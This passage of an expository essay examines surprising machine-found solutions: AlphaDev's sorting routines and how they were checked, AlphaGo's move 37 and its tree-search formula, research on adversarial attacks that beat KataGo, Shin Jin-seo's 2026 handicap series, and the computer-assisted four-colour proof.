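The routines went into libc++, a standard library that millions of people use for the programming language C++. This was the first change to that part of the library in over a decade. DeepMind's engineers worked out what AlphaDev's machine code did, rewrote it in C++, and submitted that version for review. For the five-number routine, they started from a 43-instruction program instead of the 42-instruction one because it led to more efficient C++.

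### Shorter and faster routines by hand

Mankowitz and colleagues also claimed to have proved, by a brute-force search lasting more than three days, that no program with fewer than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. Within weeks, Neri (2023) published two shorter programs in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*.

One of Neri's programs has 14 instructions and uses a loop. Since AlphaDev's program has no branches, DeepMind could reply that the claim was only about branch-free programs. Neri's other program has 15 instructions and no branches. It makes three comparisons, combines the results into a single number and uses a small table to find where each input belongs. To combine the results, it subtracts a register from itself with the carry, then doubles it and adds the carry, much as Massalin's sign function does. This trick looked bizarre in 1987, but by the time of Neri's program,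 a programmer could use it by hand.

Neri also wrote a plain C++ version, which compilers turned into 18 instructions. In his tests, AlphaDev's 17-instruction program took 1.06 to 1.29 times as long as the C++ version, depending on the compiler and processor. He thinks someone had very likely written the C++ version before him.

This is good evidence that people can find such routines too. It doesn't show that they would have found the swap move without AlphaDev, and Neri had a published target to beat. People had left the old library code alone for over a decade, perhaps because few thought saving one instruction was worth the effort.

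*Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2025) used A* search, a classical AI method that involves no learning and extends the most promising partial programs first. On an ordinary notebook computer, it found sorting routines in about a hundredth of the time AlphaDev took. The search was limited to four kinds of instruction: one that copies a value, one that compares two values, and two that copy depending on the comparison. Within that set, the shortest program for sorting three numbers has 11 instructions, or 17 with the three that load the numbers from memory and the three that store them. DeepMind's figure is therefore right for this set, and its proof could cover programs limited to it, but Neri's shorter programs use other instructions.

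Ullrich and Hack listed every shortest program for sorting three numbers and timed them to choose the fastest. For four numbers there were too many to list, so they tested a sample and found one that ran faster than the best known routine. They also proved that no correct program for sorting four numbers has fewer than 20 instructions. Loading and storing the numbers adds eight, so AlphaDev and the human benchmark had both reached the minimum of 28.

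### Checking every case

Ullrich and Hack checked each program on every ordering of the numbers 1 to n, which is 6 lists for three numbers and 24 for four. This is much stronger than ordinary testing because the programs contain no constants and only compare their inputs with each other. A program that sorts 3, 1, 2 will therefore also sort 900, 4, 17.

The argument doesn't cover ties, however. Suppose a program for two numbers sets its first output to zero, then fills in the right value if the first number is smaller, and does the same if it is larger. It sorts any two different numbers, but turns 5, 5 into 0, 5. The three-number program that Ullrich and Hack print handles ties correctly. Tests can easily cover ties too, since including them raises the number of possible orderings of three numbers from 6 to only 13.

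A well-known shortcut for checking sorting programs is also unsafe here. A traditional sorting network is a fixed series of steps that each compare two numbers and swap them if necessary. Programmers can check one by trying only lists of zeros and ones. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts every four-item list of zeros and ones but fails to sort 4, 3, 2, 1. The shortcut fails because machine code can separate comparing numbers from copying them, which a sorting network never does.

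### Why the oddness costs little

Sorting suits this kind of search because its specification is exact and a finite test can cover it completely. AlphaDev also produced a routine that decodes numbers in a Google data format roughly three times as fast as the human version. The specification for decoding is also exact, but the team scored the routine's correctness on 80 inputs covering common uses, which leaves much more room for an unnoticed error.

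The routines are also short enough for someone to work out why they are right, and the unusual code is confined to them. Massalin recommended using the superoptimizer on small sections of code, so that the programmer keeps "the overall logical flow that makes a program maintainable". In libc++, a comment above the C++ version of the swap move documents the requirement that two of the three numbers already be in order. Most programmers never see that comment because they only call the library's sort function. The few people who maintain the routine for five numbers can test any change on all 541 possible orderings, including ties.

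## AlphaGo's move 37

A single move in Go is harder to check than a sorting routine. The rules determine who won, but the quality of any one move among two hundred, including AlphaGo's move 37, can only be estimated.

AlphaGo played move 37 in Seoul on 10 March 2016, in the second of five games against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles. Five months earlier, the program had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. But experts found errors in its play in those games, and Lee predicted he would win in a landslide. He lost the first game and said afterwards that AlphaGo had made one move no human would have played. He then lost the second and third games, which decided the match.

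### A shoulder hit on the fifth line

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. The aim is to control more of the board than the opponent. Stones never move, but a player can capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them. Territory is easiest to secure near the edge, so most early stones go on the third line from the edge, which is good for territory, or the fourth, which gives more influence over the centre.

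A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side towards the centre. The Korean daily Kyunghyang Shinmun describes it as a way to hold back the opponent's influence before it grows. The target is normally on the third line, so the shoulder hit goes on the fourth. The defender then usually extends along the third line and takes the territory underneath, while the attacker gets a wall of stones facing the centre. Players consider this a fair trade.

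The trade looks worse against a stone on the fourth line. A stone on the third line has two intersections between it and the edge, while one on the fourth has three, so the attacker gives away 50% more territory. Traditional teaching held that influence in the centre was not worth that much.

Lee, playing White, placed move 36 on the fourth line from the right-hand edge. AlphaGo replied with move 37, a shoulder hit on the fifth line. Lee answered directly beside it, each player added one more stone nearby, and AlphaGo played move 41 in another part of the board. The exchange gave AlphaGo no immediate gain that would have explained move 37.

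### The first reactions

Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, was giving the English commentary. According to a textbook chapter published by Manning, he moved the stone on his demonstration board and looked around as if to check that he had the right move. The next day he told the *American Go E-Journal* that he still didn't "really understand the mechanics of it", although he knew by then that AlphaGo had won. He also called the move creative and unique.

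Fan Hui was more emphatic, saying on a Google Arts & Culture exhibition page that the move "goes against all conventional teaching" and that no experienced human would ever have played it. He credits it to a program that was free of human tradition and had learned the game for itself. This is not quite right about the version that played Lee, which first learned from human games and still used what it had learned from them when it chose its moves.

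Lee had two hours for the whole game and spent 12 minutes of them on his reply, according to Manning, or 15 according to other accounts. He had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but he says on Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page that this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

An Younggil, another professional, was more measured. He called move 37 "a rare and intriguing shoulder hit" but thought Lee's answer was exquisite. He reserved the word "brilliant" for three moves AlphaGo played more than a hundred turns later.

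### One in ten thousand

After the match, Google wrote that "based on our data" move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. The figure came from AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the program that assigns each legal move a probability of being chosen. Nobody had counted how often people played the move, because almost no position that far into a game ever occurs twice.

DeepMind trained this network to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from games on an internet Go server, mostly between strong amateurs. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) reports that the network correctly predicted the player's move 57 per cent of the time in positions it had not seen before.

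The 1 in 10,000 figure is a model's estimate of what strong online players would do. One can check such estimates in bulk by collecting moves that the network rated at 1 in 10,000 and counting how often people played them, but that would test the average over many positions, not the figure for this one. The figure also doesn't directly describe a professional with two hours on his clock, so it can't fully support Fan Hui's phrase "no experienced human player".

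The figure of 1 in 10,000 is also less striking than it sounds. There were 325 empty points on the board, so a player choosing at random would have picked move 37 about once in 325 tries. The network gave the move a probability about 30 times lower than that. But most of the empty points in any position are places where no expert would play, and the network has to give those tiny probabilities too. If 250 of them each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, people would play one of them about once in 40 turns. Google gave the same figure for the move with which Lee won the fourth game.

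A low probability therefore shows only that a move is unusual, not whether it is good. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, says on the Google Arts & Culture page that anyone can play an original move by playing at random, but that a creative move must also be effective.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo had a second network, the value network, which estimated who would win from a given position. It learned from self-play, in which the program played against versions of itself. AlphaGo also had a cruder, much faster predictor of human moves. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts its accuracy at only 24 per cent, but it predicted a move in two millionths of a second, about 1,500 times faster than the main policy network, so AlphaGo could use it to play a game out to the end.

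AlphaGo combined these parts in a search. Starting from the current position on the board, it followed a promising line of moves until it reached a position it had not yet examined. It evaluated that position with the value network and a fast play-out, and added the result to the running average for every move along the line. After repeating this process many times from the current position, it played the move it had visited most often.

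The policy network came in at each step down the line, when the program had to decide which move to look at next. It took the move with the highest value of

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

Q is the average result of the move so far, on a scale from -1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P is the move's probability according to the policy network trained on human games, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant that sets the weight of the second term. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020), by researchers at DeepMind and Columbia University, gives this formula for the AlphaGo family of programs. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) still uses the same rule.

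The second term is a bonus for moves that the search has rarely visited. It is large for moves that people often play, grows slowly as the search goes on, and shrinks each time the program visits the move. An example with invented numbers shows how the search can come to try a very unusual move. In this example, c is 5. The usual move has P = 0.3 and Q = 0.1, and has received all the visits so far. The rare move has P = 0.0001, no visits, and a starting Q of 0.

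| Visits to the position | Score of the usual move | Score of the rare move |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.100 + 0.047 = 0.147 | 0 + 0.016 = 0.016 |
| 100,000 | 0.100 + 0.005 = 0.105 | 0 + 0.158 = 0.158 |

After 1,000 visits, the search still passes over the rare move. It would first try the move at about 46,000 visits, when the move's score becomes the higher one.

One visit halves the rare move's bonus, from 0.107 to about 0.054. If the first result is 0, the usual move is ahead again, and the search will not return to the rare one until about 172,000 visits. If the first result is 0.6, the rare move's score is about 0.65, and the search keeps visiting it as long as its average stays high enough. AlphaGo would play the rare move only if it collected more visits than the usual move, which already had 46,000.

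In this scheme, human habit decides how long a move waits for its first try, and has less and less influence after that. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* makes this precise. Write y(a) for the share of visits that the search gives to move a, and A for the number of legal moves. The shares come close to those that maximise

$$\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(P, y), \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{A+N}$$

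The first part is the expected result. The second part penalizes departures from what people would play, using KL, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With c = 5 and 325 legal moves, λ is about 0.119 after 1,000 visits and 0.016 after 100,000. AlphaGo's search therefore behaves roughly like a reviewer who is wary of unconventional solutions at first but relies less on that wariness as results come in.

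A search with too few simulations would never have tried move 37. The DeepMind and Columbia paper lists this as a weakness of the method, since some moves need a very large number of simulations before the program tries them even once. Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, raises the same possibility about move 37. She finds nothing in DeepMind's 2016 *Nature* paper on AlphaGo to suggest that the program evaluated every legal move at least once.

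Bailey also argues that the move's high value must have come from the value network, and so from self-play, because the fast play-outs imitated human moves. This seems likely but does not quite follow. The play-outs began from positions after the move, so they could give it a high value even though the predictor used in them would hardly ever have selected it. Her broader conclusion is sound. Training and search both involved chance, and a slightly different AlphaGo might have played something else.

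### Resemblance and strength

DeepMind refined a copy of the human-trained policy network through self-play, and the new network beat the original in 80 per cent of games. Without search, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source Go program, while a network that had learned only from human games won 11 per cent. In the 2016 paper, however, the original network guided the search better than the refined one, and the AlphaGo that played Lee used this weaker, more human-like network to suggest moves.

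The 2016 paper suggests that this was probably because people choose from a wider range of good moves, whereas the refined network concentrated on the single move it rated best. The formula shows why that could matter. If the usual move is the same as in the example and the policy network gives a good alternative a probability of 0.1, the search tries the alternative after three visits. If the network gives it only 0.001, the search needs about 900. *Learning to Play* still calls the result surprising and says that researchers need to do more work to understand it. Whatever the explanation, resemblance to human play was useful here for choosing which moves to search. The evaluation of those moves came largely from the value network, which DeepMind had trained on games played by the stronger, less human-like policy network.

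The second finding comes from AlphaGo Zero, a successor that started from random play and trained without human games. Google DeepMind (2017) reported that it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee. The two programs differed in other ways too, so that result alone does not show that learning without human games was the reason. The AlphaGo Zero paper includes a more useful comparison between a network trained on expert games and one trained by self-play.

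*Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that the network trained on expert games was stronger at first. The self-play network became better at predicting who would win a game after about 15 hours of training, and became the stronger player after about 20. It finished about 500 points ahead on the Elo rating scale, a gap that means winning about 95 per cent of the time. Yet at every stage it was worse at predicting experts' moves. Discover quotes the researchers as saying that AlphaGo Zero may have been learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

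Some disagreement with the experts was inevitable, because a player much better than they are must choose different moves where they make mistakes. Above a certain level of play, perfectly predicting expert moves would therefore be a bad sign. During the first 20 hours, however, while the self-play network was still weak, copying people produced better play.

Making a system stronger can also make it play more like a human. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) added search to a policy that imitated human chess and Go players, with a penalty for straying from that policy. The combination played better than imitation alone and predicted human moves more accurately. People also look ahead when they play, so a model of them without search leaves out part of what they do.

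### How far the move decided the game

AlphaGo's win is very weak evidence that move 37 was good. Suppose, using invented figures, that AlphaGo would have won 80 per cent of games from that position if the move was good and 70 per cent if it was a slight mistake. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the win should afterwards put the chance that the move was good at 53 per cent. Telling those winning rates apart by ordinary statistical standards would take about 300 games with the move and 300 with an alternative.

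AlphaGo also won the first and third games, without move 37. It was probably the better player by then, and might well have won the second game with a conventional move.

It is also unclear from the course of the game how much move 37 mattered. Lee said he never felt ahead, and Hassabis said AlphaGo's own estimate favoured it from about the middle of the game. But the professional commentators could not tell at that stage who was leading, and An Younggil thought control passed back and forth several times before the endgame. If he was right, move 37 did not decide the game by itself.

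AlphaGo's own search is better evidence that move 37 was good, because it must have compared the move with the alternatives many thousands of times. But the same program later lost all 100 games it played against AlphaGo Zero, even though it played the moves its search selected in every game. AlphaGo was a very strong player, but a stronger one might reject move 37.

The natural way to check move 37 now would be to have a later program estimate AlphaGo's chances of winning after that move and after each alternative, though a still stronger program could revise the estimates. On its page about the match, Google DeepMind calls the move "pivotal" and says it upended centuries of traditional wisdom, but cites no such estimate.

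Another reason to be careful about apparent mistakes is that AlphaGo tried to maximise its chance of winning and ignored the margin. It would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20 points. People tend to treat a bigger lead as a safer one, so AlphaGo seemed to be playing badly when it gave away points it did not need. Commentators called move 167, in the same game as move 37, a blatant error, but An Younggil suggested that such moves might be better seen as a declaration of victory. In cases like these, the program was meeting its specification, which was to win, while the commentators were judging it by the size of its lead.

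It also mattered that little depended on the move after the game ended. If the move had been a mistake, AlphaGo might have lost, but nobody would have had to repair the position later or explain it to a new colleague.

### The tenth anniversary

On 10 March 2026, ten years to the day after the game, Hassabis (2026) wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that commentators first took the move for a mistake, "but it proved to be decisive". He says that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win, and he calls this "incredible foresight". Press coverage repeated the claim. ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’* calls the move a decisive factor, and Kyunghyang Shinmun writes that it became clear over time that the move had decided the game.

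The word "foresight" can mislead here, because AlphaGo cannot have foreseen the particular position in which the stone proved useful. As ITPro notes, a player has around 250 possible moves each turn, so there are roughly 10 to the power of 240 ways to continue for a hundred moves. AlphaGo's value network could recognise that positions with a stone in such a place tended to turn out well, which is impressive in itself. Stones never move, so one near the centre has a fair chance of mattering in a later fight.

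Hassabis writes that DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve had "its own Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. The comparison understates AlphaEvolve's result, because anyone can use algebra to confirm that a method of multiplying matrices works, as with AlphaDev's swap move, without relying on who won a game.

He also claims less for the move than many people who cite it. He calls it a "glimpse" of AI's potential to think outside the box, and says that true invention would require something more, such as creating a game as deep and elegant as Go. In his comment for the anniversary, printed alongside, Lee calls the match as a whole a "roadmap from the future" and does not mention move 37.

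According to the Egyptian news site El Balad, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 7 August 2026 that unexpected AI solutions, which were extraordinary in 2016, are now familiar in medicine, engineering and programming. If so, people who defend strange-looking solutions no longer have to rely on move 37 alone. But El Balad's summary gives no figure for how many unexpected proposals in those fields turned out to be wrong.

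## Go after AlphaGo: what players learned and where the programs fail

Professional Go players have trained with programs stronger than themselves since about 2017, so there is now a fair amount of evidence on whether the programs' unusual moves have helped people. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of such a benefit in more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game because people seemed to learn from AI mainly early in the game.

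### Better and newer moves after 2016

To judge the moves, the researchers used KataGo, a strong open-source program that learned through self-play. In every position KataGo picked its own move, then estimated the winning chance W after that move and after the one the professional had actually played. The quality of the professional's move is

$$100 - (W_{\text{KataGo}} - W_{\text{human}})$$

so a move that leaves a 49 per cent chance of winning, where KataGo's choice would have left 52, scores 97.

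A game's novelty score is 60 minus the number of the first move at which its sequence of moves differs from that of every earlier game in the collection. A game that first differs at move 10 scores 50, and one that first differs at move 20 scores 40.

Quality barely rose between 1950 and 2016, which the researchers had not expected, and then rose sharply. Novelty had been slowly falling, because it gets harder to play something new early in a game as more games are collected, but it also jumped after 2016. The table combines the two measures, showing average quality in percentage points compared with other moves before 2016, adjusted for the player and the move number.

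| | The move that broke with precedent | All other moves |
|---|---|---|
| Before superhuman programs | -0.61 | 0 |
| After superhuman programs | +0.50 | +0.60 |

Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so by simple addition, a gain of 0.60 percentage points per move would raise a player's winning chance from 50 to about 68 per cent by move 60 against someone who had not improved. But this figure is based on KataGo's estimates, which assume very strong play from then on. Between two people, later mistakes would cancel some of the advantage.

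Moves that broke with precedent improved most, by 1.11 points. Before 2016 they were on average slightly worse than other moves, as one would expect if convention were a good guide, and afterwards they were about as good. The comparison is rough because the "other moves" include everything played after the break, when the game was already in a position nobody had seen. A new sequence can also consist entirely of moves that look ordinary.

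Three results suggest that players did not simply memorise what the programs did. Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40 per cent of professionals' moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves still showed a similar improvement. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, where players could hardly have memorised the answers, because by move 21, 99 per cent of games no longer matched any earlier game in the record. The researchers also added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the collection, dated just before AlphaGo's victory so that copied sequences would no longer count as new, and the rise in novelty hardly changed.

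These tests make pure copying unlikely, but they don't establish what caused the improvement. Nearly all professionals gained access to the programs at about the same time, so there is no comparable group that went without. Still, after 66 years with little change, the sudden improvement would be quite a coincidence if the programs had nothing to do with it. It is much less certain that novelty led to the better play, and the researchers leave that question open. Players may have become better judges of a position by practising with the programs, and changed their openings for other reasons.

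Using KataGo to judge moves also introduces a bias. Players who train with such programs will come to choose the moves the programs rate highly, and the index counts this as improvement even when those moves are mistakes. Most of them are presumably good moves, since KataGo is much stronger than any person.

### Grandmasters and AlphaZero's plans

A Go program shows which move it rates highest, but not why. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract some of the reasons behind AlphaZero's chess moves, which it had learned through self-play, and teach them to people.

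When AlphaZero examines a position, each layer of its neural network turns the position into a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists, which they wrote as a vector v. For each concept they solved

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that } v \text{ satisfies the constraints for that concept}$$

The method minimises the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. This pushes most entries to zero, which removes information irrelevant to the concept. The researchers used AlphaZero's search as well as its network because they wanted ideas that motivate a plan over several moves.

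They then filtered out most of what people would already know by keeping only concepts that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. They also tried to teach each concept to another AI system that lacked it, and kept those that helped it with a task. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles. In one, most players would continue an attack by capturing with the rook on h5. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board, which the researchers say is the only plan that keeps the advantage.

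Four top grandmasters tried such puzzles, studied AlphaZero's answers and then tried again. They got better at finding AlphaZero's moves, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated the plans. So strong players can learn at least some strategies that differ from traditional human principles.

The researchers tested only four grandmasters. They compared them with their own earlier performance, so some of the gain may have come from practice. They also measured performance by agreement with AlphaZero, so a grandmaster who noticed that the answer was often a quiet regrouping move would have scored better without understanding anything deeper. Because the researchers had dropped concepts they could not teach to another AI system, the experiment can't show what share of AlphaZero's unusual ideas people could learn.

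### The fourth game against Lee Sedol

The unusual moves in these studies came from programs playing well, but AlphaGo also played some that were bad. In the fourth game of the 2016 match, after losing the first three, Lee Sedol used move 78 to wedge a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the centre of the board. AlphaGo's policy network had given this move as low a probability as move 37. AlphaGo answered badly, followed with several moves that made no sense to the commentators, and lost.

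People watching had no reliable way to distinguish these moves from move 37. In both cases, AlphaGo put a stone where no professional would have, for no visible gain. Players usually test a suspicious move by reading out what follows, but this can't settle much if the benefit might appear a hundred moves later. Professionals had also just learned over three games that their first impression of AlphaGo's moves could be wrong, and a commentator who applied that lesson here would have given the bad moves too much credit.

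AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin, so when it was ahead it gave away points it did not need. This was harmless, but the same approach produces bad moves when a program is behind. If every continuation loses against good play, the program will favour any line in which the opponent might blunder, however crude the threat.

At first, even AlphaGo's own estimate of its chances would not have distinguished its mistake from a brilliant move. Hassabis wrote during the game that the mistake came at move 79, when the estimated chance of winning was still about 70 per cent, and that the estimate collapsed only around move 87. The search formula is a likely reason the position arose, since it delays examining improbable moves by the opponent as well as the program's own.

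### Beating KataGo with a ring

Lee found a weakness in one game, while Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) searched for weaknesses systematically in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It started from random play and learned from games against fixed copies of KataGo, moving on to stronger copies as it improved. It could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position, but had no access to the network's internal settings. Training it took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

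A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker exploited this by tricking KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers fixed this by preventing KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, which made little difference to its ordinary strength. They then trained a second attacker against the repaired version.

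The second attack relies on the rule that a player captures a group of stones by filling the last empty point the group touches. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a closed ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually still save the ring, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late, and the attacker captures the whole ring at once.

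This attacker won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo playing without search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which the researchers estimate makes it much stronger than the best human players, the attacker still won 1,007 of 1,052 games, or 95.7 per cent. It won 72 per cent of games against the original version of KataGo when that version searched 10 million positions per move.

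The attacker is a poor player that loses to amateurs. An amateur can therefore beat the attacker, the attacker can beat KataGo, and KataGo can beat any professional. The researchers used these results to rule out the possibility that they had merely trained a stronger Go program.

Training against itself is probably why KataGo had not learned to handle the rings. A copy of KataGo would seldom play the weak moves that lead to a ring, and if it did, its opponent would have the same blind spot. Self-play tests a program only against opponents similar to itself, but winning at Go means beating any opponent. Extra search helps only in part, presumably because it uses the same network to evaluate most of the positions it reaches.

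Wang and colleagues report that human experts learned the attack well enough to beat several superhuman programs consistently, without a computer's help. This is another case of people learning a strange strategy from a machine, though this one exploits other machines.

In these games, conventional judgement was right about KataGo. A competent player who saw it ignore an endangered ring of its stones would call this a mistake, and the next few moves would prove the player right.

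### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested how well this worked. After further training against the December 2023 version of KataGo, an earlier attacker won 65 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

In February 2024 the developer added positions from that attacker and another to the training data. The researchers then trained a new attacker, which won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

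The fall from 95.7 to 65 per cent suggests that the training helped, although the two figures are only roughly comparable because the attackers also differ. But a program far stronger than any person was still losing most of its games to a specialised opponent. The later attackers used the same basic trick, but varied the shape of the stones inside the ring or made the ring longer and larger. The paper notes that the variations in the inside shape hardly affect correct play and are easy for a person to handle. A person who understands why one ring is in danger will recognise the next, whereas KataGo seems to have learned something narrower, closer to a list of dangerous rings.

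### Shin Jin-seo's series in 2026

A person has since beaten KataGo by playing good Go, though with a two-stone handicap. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game series in Seoul that marked ten years since Lee's match. Headlines such as PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* leave out the handicap, which was the main condition.

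Shin played Black in each game and had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun, this head start was worth 18.5 points, and his estimated chance of winning at the outset was 99 per cent. He had five hours per game plus one 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards.

| Game | Date | Result | Moves |
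|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

KataGo won the first game after playing a strange second move. According to Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, it approached Black's corner stone from three spaces away, whereas people would normally come closer or extend along the side. Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point. But it made his month of preparation useless, and he felt he never got to play the game he wanted.

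If Shin was right, the move was a slight mistake that worked very well against him. KataGo had no information about his preparation, so the surprise was luck. It is also unclear how much the surprise mattered, because the estimated winning chances first turned against him about a hundred moves later, in a fight along the lower side.

In the second game Shin used a sequence of 53 moves that settled about a quarter of the board. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that professionals call it the "AlphaGo joseki" (a joseki is an established sequence of moves) because AlphaGo made it popular. Shin could play these moves, which people had learned from programs, quickly and accurately. They left KataGo less room to complicate the game, which helped him win.

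In the third game, by contrast, he spent 2 minutes and 25 seconds on his first move and then deliberately left the line he had studied with AI, although it had given him excellent winning chances in practice, Kyunghyang Shinmun reports. Later he accepted a small loss in the upper right corner to keep the position simple. The commentator Park Jung-sang, quoted by Segye Ilbo, thought he took the loss knowingly and singled out the choice for praise.

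Shin would score lower for such a choice on the quality index from the study of professional moves, because KataGo's estimates assume very strong play afterwards. But a person with a large lead can benefit from giving up a few points for an easy position.

Before the series, Shin said that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". Afterwards, in The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he said he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with a two-stone handicap. Three games are too few to show whether he could, because a player with only a 30 per cent chance of winning each game would win at least two of the three about 22 per cent of the time.

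The result is still impressive. KataGo had previously dominated professionals when giving them two stones, and had sometimes won when giving three or four. Shin told Korea JoongAng Daily, in *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*, that at first he could not win a single practice game at two stones. Park credits ten years of training with AI, and thinks even three stones would have been difficult without it.

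Shin may now be stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee in 2016. Chosun Online (2026) cites an estimate that this version would need three stones to play today's KataGo on equal terms, whereas Shin needs about two. The comparison is speculative, because the three-stone figure is only an estimate and the ring attack shows that results against one opponent may not hold against another.

The series also does not show whether the ring attack still works. Shin said that in AlphaGo's day a player could lure the program into mistakes with clever moves, but now has to "meet it with skill". He planned to avoid fights and protect his lead.

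### What a winning record says about one strange move

A strong record makes a strange move more credible. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program plays 100 moves in a game and that two of them look like mistakes to an expert. Suppose also that one game in ten contains a serious error, which is always one of those two moves. A hundred games then contain 200 suspicious moves and 10 real errors. An expert who objected to every suspicious move would be wrong 95 per cent of the time, and someone who knew only the program's record would be right more often by trusting those moves.

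But the 95 per cent is an average over the positions in which the program earned its record. Against an opponent who steers the game toward rings, most of the suspicious moves at the critical moment might be errors, and the earlier victories would not reveal this. KataGo's record was excellent before anyone tried the attack. Trust in a strange move should therefore depend partly on how ordinary the position is and on whether someone has a reason to lead the program into unfamiliar positions. This is hard for a person to judge, because a position that looks ordinary to them can be one the program has hardly ever encountered.

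A weaker player's doubts are useful if his blind spots differ from the program's. An amateur who would lose every normal game to KataGo can see that it should save the ring. The same amateur would probably have rejected move 37, so his objection should lead to a further check rather than decide the matter. Using another superhuman Go program for that check might well have repeated KataGo's mistake, because the ring attack beat other such programs without any further training.

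## Mathematical proofs that no person can follow in full

A stronger Go program can always change the assessment of a move, but a theorem stays proved once every step of its proof is right, and a small program can now check the steps. Mathematicians therefore have a nearly perfect checker, yet they have argued for fifty years about what a proof is worth if nobody can follow all of it.

### The four-colour theorem

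According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border differ. The question dates from 1852. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a gap. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer.

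Their argument supposes that some maps need five colours and takes one with the fewest regions. It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three regions meet at each corner, counting the area outside as a region. If $R_k$ is the number of regions with k neighbours, a formula of Euler's gives

$$\sum_k (6-k)\,R_k = 12$$

Only regions with five neighbours or fewer add a positive amount, so the map must contain at least one of them. Suppose it contains a region with three neighbours. Shrinking that region to nothing leaves a smaller map, which needs only four colours. The three neighbours use at most three of these. That leaves one for the missing region, so the original map doesn't need five. Kempe's argument for a region with four neighbours was also correct, but his argument for five was wrong.

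Appel and Haken replaced the case of five neighbours with a long list of larger arrangements, called configurations. They showed by hand, in hundreds of pages of diagrams, that every map of this kind contains at least one configuration on the list. They then used a computer to show that none of the configurations can occur in a smallest map needing five colours.

The published list had 1,482 configurations, down from more than 1,800 in the first version. For each one, the program examined the surrounding ring of regions. The largest rings had 14 regions, and four colours can fill such a ring in 199,291 ways, counting colourings that differ only by renaming the colours as one. Broadly, the program had to show that each relevant colouring either extended to the regions inside the ring or could be turned into one that did by swapping two colours along a chain of regions. This took more than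 a thousand hours of computer time.

The best-known mistake in Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem was in the part that people had checked by hand. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, had worked through about 40 per cent of that part when he found a significant error, which Appel and Haken repaired. In 1997 Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas published a simpler proof with 633 configurations, but it still needed a computer.

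### Tymoczko's objection

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the theorem meant changing what counts as a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can check it from beginning to end. No one had done this for the computer's part, and probably no one ever would. Mathematicians believed that part because of a computer's output, and Tymoczko compared this to believing the result of an experiment. He did not doubt the theorem, but he thought its proof had brought into mathematics a kind of evidence that had previously belonged to the natural sciences.

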